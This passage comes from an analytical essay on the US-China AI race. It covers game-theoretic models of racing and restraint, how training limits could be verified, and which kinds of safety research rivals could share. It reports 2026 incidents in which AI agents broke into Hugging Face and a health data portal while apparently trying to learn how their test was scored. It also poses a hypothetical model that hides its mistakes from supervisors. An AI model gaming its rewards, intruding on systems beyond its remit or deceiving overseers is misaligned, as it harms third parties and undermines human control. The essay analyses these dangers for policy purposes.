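| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 67% | 42% |

Less enmity makes disaster less likely in every row. More competitors usually make it more likely: with enmity of 1 and no information, having five teams raises the risk from 50 to 80 per cent. Surprisingly, teams are safest when they don't know how strong anyone is, including themselves. A team in that position chooses a middling level of safety, while one that knows it is weak, or that its rival is close behind, has a reason to take bigger risks.

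In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find that if two rival countries are only moderately hostile, or one is far behind, the country behind doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the gap is smaller, it will cut corners on safety to get ahead. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar effect of falling behind, although in that experiment a careless player endangered only its own winnings.

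This makes American chip restrictions a gamble for safety. China may see no point in taking risks if the restrictions leave it hopelessly behind, but it may take more if they leave it slightly behind and angrier. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) suggest instead that the country behind give up one kind of technology and the leader share other discoveries in return. They find that such a pact can sometimes enforce itself.

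*Safety Not Guaranteed* also warns that safety research can increase the total danger, because states deploy riskier versions of a technology once it has been made somewhat safer. The same thing can happen with the payoffs used above. If the danger is 12 per cent whether one side races or both do, racing against a restrained rival gives −3.2, and two governments that trust each other will hold back. If researchers cut the danger to 6 per cent, racing gives 3.4, so both race and the chance of catastrophe rises from zero to 6 per cent. More research could reduce that chance further, but it would have to do so before a catastrophe happened.

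### Does a worse catastrophe deter?

The models differ most on whether a large enough shared catastrophe would stop the race. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, think it could. They assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe and vary how bad it would be, how much the winner gains and how far apart the two countries are. They find four possible situations: both countries race, both pause, each does what it expects the other to do, or the leader pauses while the country behind races to overtake it.

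A pause becomes more likely as the catastrophe gets worse and as winning the race brings less advantage. It is least likely when the two countries are almost level, because a small burst of speed could then decide the race. This is a problem for the United States and China, which are fairly close. The study is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

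Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion about a race that has already begun. Each country expects the other to deploy its system anyway. Holding back would not protect a country from the catastrophe, so the expected harm is the same whether or not it deploys and doesn't affect its choice. Tan finds that a worse catastrophe even widens the range of conditions under which countries deploy at an expected loss.

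The simple model shows when this cancellation happens. Let *D* be the loss from a catastrophe, and suppose the rival is certain to race. Racing gives −*qD*, and holding back gives −10(1 − *p*) − *pD*. Racing is therefore better if

10(1 − *p*) > (*q* − *p*)*D*

If *p* and *q* are equal, *D* drops out of the comparison, and racing is better however bad the catastrophe would be. But if a second racer adds to the risk, *D* matters. With *p* at 20 per cent, the left side is 8. If *D* is 1,000 and a second racer adds just one percentage point to the risk, the right side is 10, so the country does better by staying out.

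The disagreement is therefore about whether one country's restraint makes the world safer if the other continues development. It might if a close race makes developers careless, but it would not if the leading country had already decided to deploy an unsafe system as fast as it could. Tan reads an earlier RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in a similar way. They found that a prisoner's dilemma could become a coordination game if losing control would be harmful enough, but the players in their model chose before the race began.

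*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) is more pessimistic because it defines each side's security as its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's, which is close to Grieco's formula for relative gains. It also assumes that the danger from a rival is immediate, while the danger from a badly aligned system lies in the future. On these assumptions, a pause always looks like a loss if the other side continues. A government that also counted its own survival would have a reason to stop, so much of the result comes from leaving survival out of the formula.

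*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two competing companies that can watch each other and change speed at any time. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. In the model, safety research advances at a steady rate, and the risk of disaster depends on how far the most advanced AI has moved ahead of that research. The leader can therefore reduce the danger by slowing down, so the cancellation does not occur here.

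When the risk of disaster is low, only racing is stable. When it is moderate, either racing or a shared slower pace can be stable, as in the stag hunt. When the risk is high, constant racing is no longer stable, because the leader does better to slow down even if its rival keeps racing. Faster safety research makes the slower pace easier to sustain because the companies give up less growth by waiting. In the simplest case, if safety research speeds up from 50% to 90% of the maximum speed of AI development, the level of danger needed to support restraint falls by 80%.

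Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes restraint harder at the middling level of danger, because a company that can hide its progress for long enough can build a lasting lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues found instead that information was dangerous, but the teams in their model choose their safety level once and cannot punish anyone, so all they learn is whether they need to take risks. Fudenberg and Koh's model is the better guide for two governments trying to keep an agreement, provided they learn of a violation soon enough to act.

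### What experts believe

Expert estimates fall on both sides of the 9 per cent threshold. Roussel and colleagues report that median forecasts of human extinction from AI are often around 5 per cent. In a 2023 survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a disaster on that scale. With the payoffs used here, the median forecaster would face a prisoner's dilemma, while a large minority of the researchers would want to hold back if they trusted the other side to do the same.

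This comparison is rough. The forecasters were not estimating the risk of a race between two governments, and different payoffs would move the threshold. The survey also predates the most capable current systems. But the comparison shows that informed people can disagree about the risk enough to put them in different games.

In 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that said reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Chinese scientists such as Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Concern about loss of control therefore extends beyond the United States, though the signatures don't show how large the signatories think the risk is or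 what they think governments should give up to reduce it.

Some American executives have since gone further. In September 2026 Amodei called for companies to slow the advance of AI so that safety research could catch up. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support, according to Fudenberg and Koh. Critics replied that government intervention might mainly protect the leading companies from competition. The executives' warnings deserve some weight because slowing down would cost them money, but their companies have kept building AI. They may continue because they fear being overtaken more than they fear the technology, as people in a prisoner's dilemma would.

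### The incidents of 2026

The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 gave both governments a real incident to judge rather than a forecast. OpenAI and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack, and Rendall and colleagues cite their investigations as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test they were taking would be scored. This closely fits the concern about rewards, since the agents sought a good result in a way their developers had not intended.

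The attack, and the later breach of an Australian health data portal, showed that agents can reach real systems outside the company that runs them. This makes it harder to dismiss loss of control as purely theoretical. But neither incident showed that an AI system could permanently resist people trying to stop it or had a lasting ambition to gain power. Investigators could reconstruct what the agents did in July, which might be impossible with a much more capable system.

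The incidents also provide little evidence about whether both rivals face the same danger. Both incidents involved OpenAI's agents and neither had a Chinese target, so a Chinese official could reasonably conclude that American companies need better safeguards without concluding that China should slow down.

Roussel and colleagues expect such incidents to make governments take the consequences of losing control more seriously, and so to make a pause more likely. Tan argues that disasters short of extinction will not deter a race in which the winner takes everything. In the simple model, an incident that raises a government's estimate of the danger from 2 to 6 per cent does not change its decision, because racing is still the better choice. If an incident raises the estimate from 7 to 12 per cent, the government no longer gains by racing against a rival that holds back. If the rival is already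 racing, though, the incident changes the government's decision only if it shows that joining in would add to the danger.

Both governments would also have to draw the same conclusion from an accident. If an American accident convinced only American officials that the danger was 20 per cent, while Chinese officials still put it at 5 per cent, Washington would be more frightened but mutual restraint would be no more likely.

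## Whether safety can be separated from the competition

Two governments can share ways to keep AI under control even if they disagree about how likely it is to escape. A better test for hidden faults in a model is useful whether a government puts that risk at 5 per cent or 20, and neither government has to slow its AI development to use the test. But a government can safely share such work with a competitor only if the work does not also help the competitor build stronger AI.

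### What safety research gives away

Some safety research also makes AI more capable. The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare a model's answers, a second program learns to predict which answers they prefer, and developers train the model to produce answers that this program rates highly. RLHF can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but it also makes the model much better at doing what its users ask. OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a model trained with RLHF to those of a model more than a hundred times larger that was trained without it. A government that shared RLHF with a rival purely for safety would therefore also have helped the rival build a better product.

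Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, ask how far different kinds of joint research carry this risk and three others. Joint research could:

- advance AI everywhere, including abilities that one or both sides would rather the world did not have;
- help the rival more than the country that shares;
- expose secrets about something else, such as the weak points of a country's digital infrastructure;
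- give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in software that both sides use.

They rate four areas of research against these risks:

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
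| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Protocols are written procedures and standards, such as a common definition of an AI incident, or a standard for protecting a model's parameters from theft that does not reveal any company's defences. They are the safest area for cooperation because they mostly put into writing what everyone already knows. Governments can still bend standards to their own advantage. Under World Trade Organization rules, countries should prefer international standards to domestic ones. Bucknall and colleagues say this has allowed China to justify imposing telecommunications standards that Chinese companies had largely pushed through, though they consider such cases exceptional.

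Verification researchers look for ways to check a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it. The two sides can agree beforehand which facts to check, so neither has to learn anything new about how the other's model works. The main worries are that engineers may have to reveal how their chips work, and that a partner could build in a flaw that lets it fake compliance. Publishing the code and paying outsiders to find flaws would make it harder to plant one.

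Evaluations are tests of what a model can do. A test of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon draws on knowledge that governments keep secret. Getting the best performance from a model also takes skill. Researchers found that telling models to "think step by step" improved their performance on many tasks, and some developers built the instruction into their systems. Sharing tests for bias or false statements carries much less risk.

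Infrastructure means shared computers and software. A computing centre for safety research can also train a dangerous model, and a partner could tamper with the centre. But on a shared machine, each side has a better chance of noticing what the other is doing. Jointly testing the software that monitors and restrains AI models would bear directly on loss of control, and Bucknall and colleagues also think it would be less risky for rivals than jointly testing the models themselves.

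These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and they cover only the risks of cooperation. Bucknall and colleagues leave the benefits to later research, but the safest things to share may also be the least useful. Protocols score so well because they add little to what each side knows. Tests for weapons and hacking would do the most against misuse by third parties, but they are among the hardest to share. The American and Chinese governments have already promised an incident channel, which needs only a protocol, but the testing methods that Bessent expects them to exchange could be considerably more sensitive.

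Grieco's formula gives a rough way to weigh the overlap between safety and capability. Suppose a method is worth *s* to each side as protection and also adds *c* to the rival's power. The side that shares gains *s*, its rival gains *s* + *c*, and the value of sharing becomes

U = s − kc

Sharing is worthwhile as long as *k*, the concern about the gap, is below *s*/*c*. Suppose *s* is 4. For an incident standard, *c* might be 0.5, so a government would refuse to share only if *k* exceeded 8. For a method like RLHF when it was new, *c* might also have been 4, so a government would have refused at any *k* above 1.

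Once researchers have published a method, *c* falls to almost nothing because the rival already has it. Much knowledge reaches the other side this way without any agreement. According to Bucknall and colleagues, American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other two countries. China became the largest foreign partner of American AI safety researchers in 2017, although most American papers on AI safety have no foreign co-author. The main decisions left to governments therefore concern new methods and the secret knowledge behind some tests.

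### Checking a limit on training

Inspecting a data centre raises the same trade-off as inspecting a missile base. Inspectors confirming how many chips it holds would also see which chips they are and how the owner guards the building.

A more promising approach is to check the developer's own account of what the chips have done. Yonadav Shavit proposed one such design in 2023. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was training, which an inspector could retrieve later. The developer would keep records of the training run and use them to prove that the snapshot came from a permitted run. The design aims to keep the model and its training data confidential. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could build up a large hidden stock.

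Inspectors would not have to examine many chips. Suppose a forbidden training run uses a share *f* of a country's chips, and inspectors pick *n* chips at random. The chance that they pick at least one of the chips involved is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a training run uses 10 per cent of the chips, a sample of 30 has a 96 per cent chance of including at least one chip that the run used. If it uses 1 per cent, the chance falls to 26 per cent, and inspectors would need to sample about 300 chips to reach 95 per cent. A limit on very large runs would therefore be much easier to check than a limit on small ones. However, sampling works only for chips the inspectors know about.

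These methods are not ready for use. Bucknall and colleagues say that methods for verifying chip use are at an early stage and would probably have to withstand physical tampering. They suggest spot checks on chip shipments as a backup. Some proposed devices would work regardless of the chip's design, so its maker would have to reveal less.

The Open Skies Treaty, which Bucknall and colleagues offer as a comparison, let countries make unarmed observation flights over one another's territory. The members set the cameras' resolution in advance, and the observed country could inspect the aircraft before takeoff, so each side knew roughly how much the other would see.

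Governments could begin joint research on verifying AI training before they agree on any limit. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites in the Joint Verification Experiment. Both countries remained free to continue testing, but the experiment helped them bring two treaties limiting the size of underground explosions into force in 1990. Joint research on AI training would also not restrict the competition at first, but it would give the two governments the option of a limit they could verify, which they do not have now.

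### What each measure can reach

Incident reports and shared tests add a precaution, whereas a cap or a pause on training requires mutual restraint. They protect against different dangers.

| Measure | Does it limit the race? | What it can reduce | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | No | The chance that an accident looks like an attack | A failure too fast or too large for a warning to help |
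| Shared tests | Only if a failed test delays a model | Misuse by third parties, and faults that tests can reveal | Faults that a model hides, and models that nobody submits |
| Cap on the size of training runs | Yes | Loss of control of systems that need larger runs | Misuse of existing models, and more capable systems from smaller runs |
| Pause on training | Yes | Loss of control of new systems while it lasts | Misuse and military use of existing models |

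Safety testing can turn into restraint when it reveals a fault that takes a long time to fix. Suppose an American company finds that its newest model hides its mistakes from supervisors, and a Chinese competitor is three months behind. If the company can fix the fault in a week, it keeps almost all of its lead. If the fix takes six months, the company can protect the public only by giving up its lead. An agreement to share tests does not settle whether it should protect the public or keep its lead.

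A cap on computation may gradually stop limiting anything as methods improve. If better methods halved every year the computation needed for a given ability, after three years a run under the same cap could do what takes eight times as much computation today. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap, and each time they would argue again about who loses most.

Misuse by third parties can largely be separated from the competition, as can the risk that one government mistakes the other's accident for an attack. Loss of control is only partly separable. Better monitoring can reduce failures of the kind seen in 2026 without slowing anyone down much, but a system far more capable than the people supervising it is a harder case. Locks made nuclear weapons safer without making them less powerful. If researchers invented a method of control that worked however capable an AI system became, governments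 could likewise share it and keep competing. No such method exists, and until one does, the surest protection is not to build the system, which both governments may see as giving up the advantage they are competing for.

### Why appeals to humanity lose

Leaders who want their country to give up a prize have to explain what the sacrifice protects. Political scientists use the word *securitisation* for presenting an issue as a threat so serious that it justifies exceptional measures. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* describes this as a political actor leading a community to see something as an existential threat to something it values. What people think they are protecting can matter as much as the threat. A perceived threat to the nation may lead to a crash programme to build powerful AI first, while a perceived threat to humanity may lead to an agreement not to build it.

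The political scientist Nathan Sears asked why governments so often fail to take exceptional measures to protect humanity. His dissertation, whose abstract appears in the tribute *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, examines the attempt to control atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1968 to 1972, and AI since 2014. No world authority can speak and act for humanity, so in Sears's view success depends on whether the great powers agree. Their leaders can warn either that a technology threatens everyone or that a rival threatens the nation. When they fear the rival more than the technology, they put national power first and the common effort fails.

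According to Sears, which account prevails depends on how stable the balance of power is, what influential people at home want, and what leaders believe about the threat.

All three seem unfavourable to an appeal to humanity in 2026. China is close enough to the United States to hope to catch up, so the balance is unsettled. American companies and armed forces want more capable AI, although some executives now want to build it more slowly. The president has already told the public what he thinks is at stake by saying that whoever wins SI wins.

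Sears's theory rests on few cases, and it is hard to tell whether the way leaders talk causes the rivalry or follows from it. Stalin would probably have gone on building the bomb whatever the Americans said about humanity. The Biological Weapons Convention is another problem for the theory, because the superpowers agreed to it and the Soviet Union secretly broke it. Agreement between great powers may be necessary, but in this case it was not enough without verification.

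*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) builds on Sears's ideas to explain why nuclear weapons still exist. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, the author's summary, gives two reasons. The first is that people disagreed about whether the bomb threatened humanity's survival when scientists invented it, and by the time most of them recognised the danger, governments had built their defences around it and removing it had become difficult. The second is that the bomb seems to make major wars rarer, although a war would be far worse if deterrence ever failed. People alive now get most of the benefit, while much of the expected harm falls on other countries and later generations.

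Fear of nuclear war alone did not overcome this. In surveys during and after the Cold War, many Americans and Russians said they had a sizeable chance of dying in a nuclear war, yet most did not name it among their country's biggest problems. They thought it was far in the future or that they could do nothing about it.

The summary suggests that AI might become locked in too, and borrows an image from Yudkowsky and Soares in which competing companies climb a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings five times as much money as the one before, but the top rung kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung that is. If each new rung has a 2 per cent chance of being the top one, a leader who thinks only about the next rung may accept that risk every time, but after 35 rungs the chance of disaster is slightly more than half.

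Sears (2020), in *Existential Security*, proposed making the survival of humanity the central aim of security policy, and warned that treating threats to that survival as matters of national security could make them worse. In a reply with the same main title, Hobson and Corry (2023) ask whether this would protect humanity or extend power across the globe. The worry is reasonable, because a government that claimed to act for the whole species could justify almost anything, including an attack on a rival's data centres.

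*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* favors dealing with AI through ordinary politics rather than systematically treating it as a security threat. That approach would suit incident standards and product testing, but it is harder to see how it would produce a pause, which would require a very large sacrifice from companies and armed forces.

The two appeals also overlap more than Sears's contrast implies, because a nation cannot survive the end of humanity. *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) makes this point about nuclear weapons. A president could therefore defend restraint as a way of protecting Americans, but he would have to convince them that the technology was more dangerous to them than a Chinese lead. The two governments in the models of a race disagreed on this same judgement about risk.

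### Reagan's alien threat

On 21 September 1987 President Reagan told the United Nations General Assembly that he sometimes thought "how quickly our differences worldwide would vanish" if aliens threatened the Earth. He had already discussed the idea with Gorbachev at their first summit, in Geneva in 1985, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to fight UFOs* (2009).

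The rest of the speech (Reagan Library, 1987) shows that many of those differences remained. Reagan told the Soviet Union to leave Afghanistan and accused it of making false claims about the American navy in the Persian Gulf. He defended the Strategic Defense Initiative, his planned missile shield, which Moscow strongly opposed. But he also announced that the two governments had agreed in principle on what became the INF Treaty that December.

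A leader can evidently appeal to humanity and compete with a rival in the same speech, and the rival may still sign a treaty. It is much less clear that the appeal helped bring about the treaty, since the missile negotiations were nearly finished by the time of the speech.

An alien invasion would be far easier to unite against than most real dangers. It would be a purely external hazard, since no government would have built the invaders or planned to use them against another. Reagan saw that the world had no such enemy, and asked whether war was already "an alien force" among its peoples. But governments prepare for war because they think it may protect them or get them something they want. Each side likewise hopes to use AI to its own advantage. Officials who believe they can control it will not see it as a common enemy, even if they accept that it would be dangerous in other hands.

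### The case for keeping them apart

If the American and Chinese governments had to settle their rivalry before discussing AI safety, they might never discuss it. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, argue that the two can hold such talks while competing, as rivals did on nuclear safety during the Cold War. To find subjects for the talks, they compared 44 American and Chinese documents, including laws, government policies and company papers, and coded passages by the risks and remedies mentioned. The two countries' concerns overlapped at least moderately on every major category of risk except privacy. The overlap was strong on whether users can find out how a system works and whether it is reliable.

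These findings are encouraging, but they describe the concerns each side states, not what it would give up. Siddiqui and colleagues collected the documents in April 2024, and one of the most important American ones was a Biden executive order that Trump has since revoked. They quote Vice President JD Vance as saying that the AI future "will not be won by hand-wringing about safety". Shared worries about reliability may survive this change of tone, since an unreliable system is bad for whoever uses it.

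Scientists outside government can also keep talking when officials do not. Siddiqui and colleagues describe a series of unofficial meetings, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, at which researchers from both countries agreed on "red lines" that AI systems should not cross, such as copying themselves without human approval or deceiving regulators. Siddiqui is also a lead author of the Bucknall study and works at the Safe AI Forum, which organises the dialogues, so he has a professional interest in their success.

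In a Moscow speech, *Speech given by the General Secretary of the Central Committee*, Gorbachev (1987) said that trust comes from solving common problems together. He rejected the idea that rivals must trust each other before they disarm or cooperate.

Whether small agreements build trust depends on how tempting they are to break. Suppose Washington thinks Beijing has a 40 per cent chance of being a reliable partner, and that a reliable partner keeps any promise 95 per cent of the time. An unreliable partner keeps an easy promise, such as reporting accidents, 80 per cent of the time because doing so requires little sacrifice. It keeps a hard promise, such as limiting its training runs, only 20 per cent of the time.

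| What Washington sees Beijing do | Washington's new estimate that Beijing is reliable |
|---|---|
| Keep one easy promise | 44% |
| Keep five easy promises | 61% |
| Keep one hard promise | 76% |

These numbers are invented, and each promise is treated as a separate test. In this example, five easy promises leave Washington just short of the 62.5 per cent confidence that a government with a strong fear of defeat needed before it would hold back, while one demanding promise would be enough.

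A rival can learn more from a gesture that requires sacrifice, but it may simply accept the advantage. Gorbachev had already tried such a gesture, recalling in the same speech that the Soviet Union had unilaterally stopped its nuclear tests and extended the halt more than once. The United States kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed ten days after the speech.

### The case against

Sears's argument counts against leaving the competition alone. If leaders keep telling the public that AI decides which nation wins, an incident channel will not change their priorities when safety requires giving something up. *Against Aschenbrenner* applies Sears's theory to Leopold Aschenbrenner's call for an American lead. On this view, presenting superintelligence as a matter of national security undermines the cooperation that would protect everyone. Bessent's claim that human control and the race are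 "two very different" matters would then be mistaken, because the race puts human control at risk.

Those who favour separate talks can reply that a limited agreement is better than none. A channel that prevents one accidental conflict was worth setting up, even if it does nothing about superintelligence. If negotiators tied the channel to chips, tariffs or Taiwan, a quarrel over any of these could end it. This is a good reply as long as people do not then forget the larger danger, as many did after the test ban of 1963.

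Another objection is that a rival may see "safety" as a way to hold it back, as Sullivan said Chinese officials did. A call for caution may look like another restriction when it comes from a government that already restricts chip sales to China.

Bucknall and colleagues suggest a partial answer: start with work that transfers little capability and reveals few secrets. This should be enough for protocols. Suspicion is harder to avoid with a limit on training, because the choice of limit affects who is ahead.

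Suppose the largest American training run uses 100 units of computing power and the largest Chinese run uses 60. If both countries freeze their runs at these sizes, the American lead stays at 40 units. If they instead cap all runs at 100, American companies have to stop increasing the size of their runs at once, while Chinese companies can continue until they draw level. Both agreements rule out runs above 100, so they offer similar protection against losing control of a larger system. Washington would still prefer the freeze and Beijing the cap, and each could sincerely call its choice the safe one. A cap of 80 would be safer than either, but American companies would have to shrink their largest runs while Chinese companies could still expand theirs.
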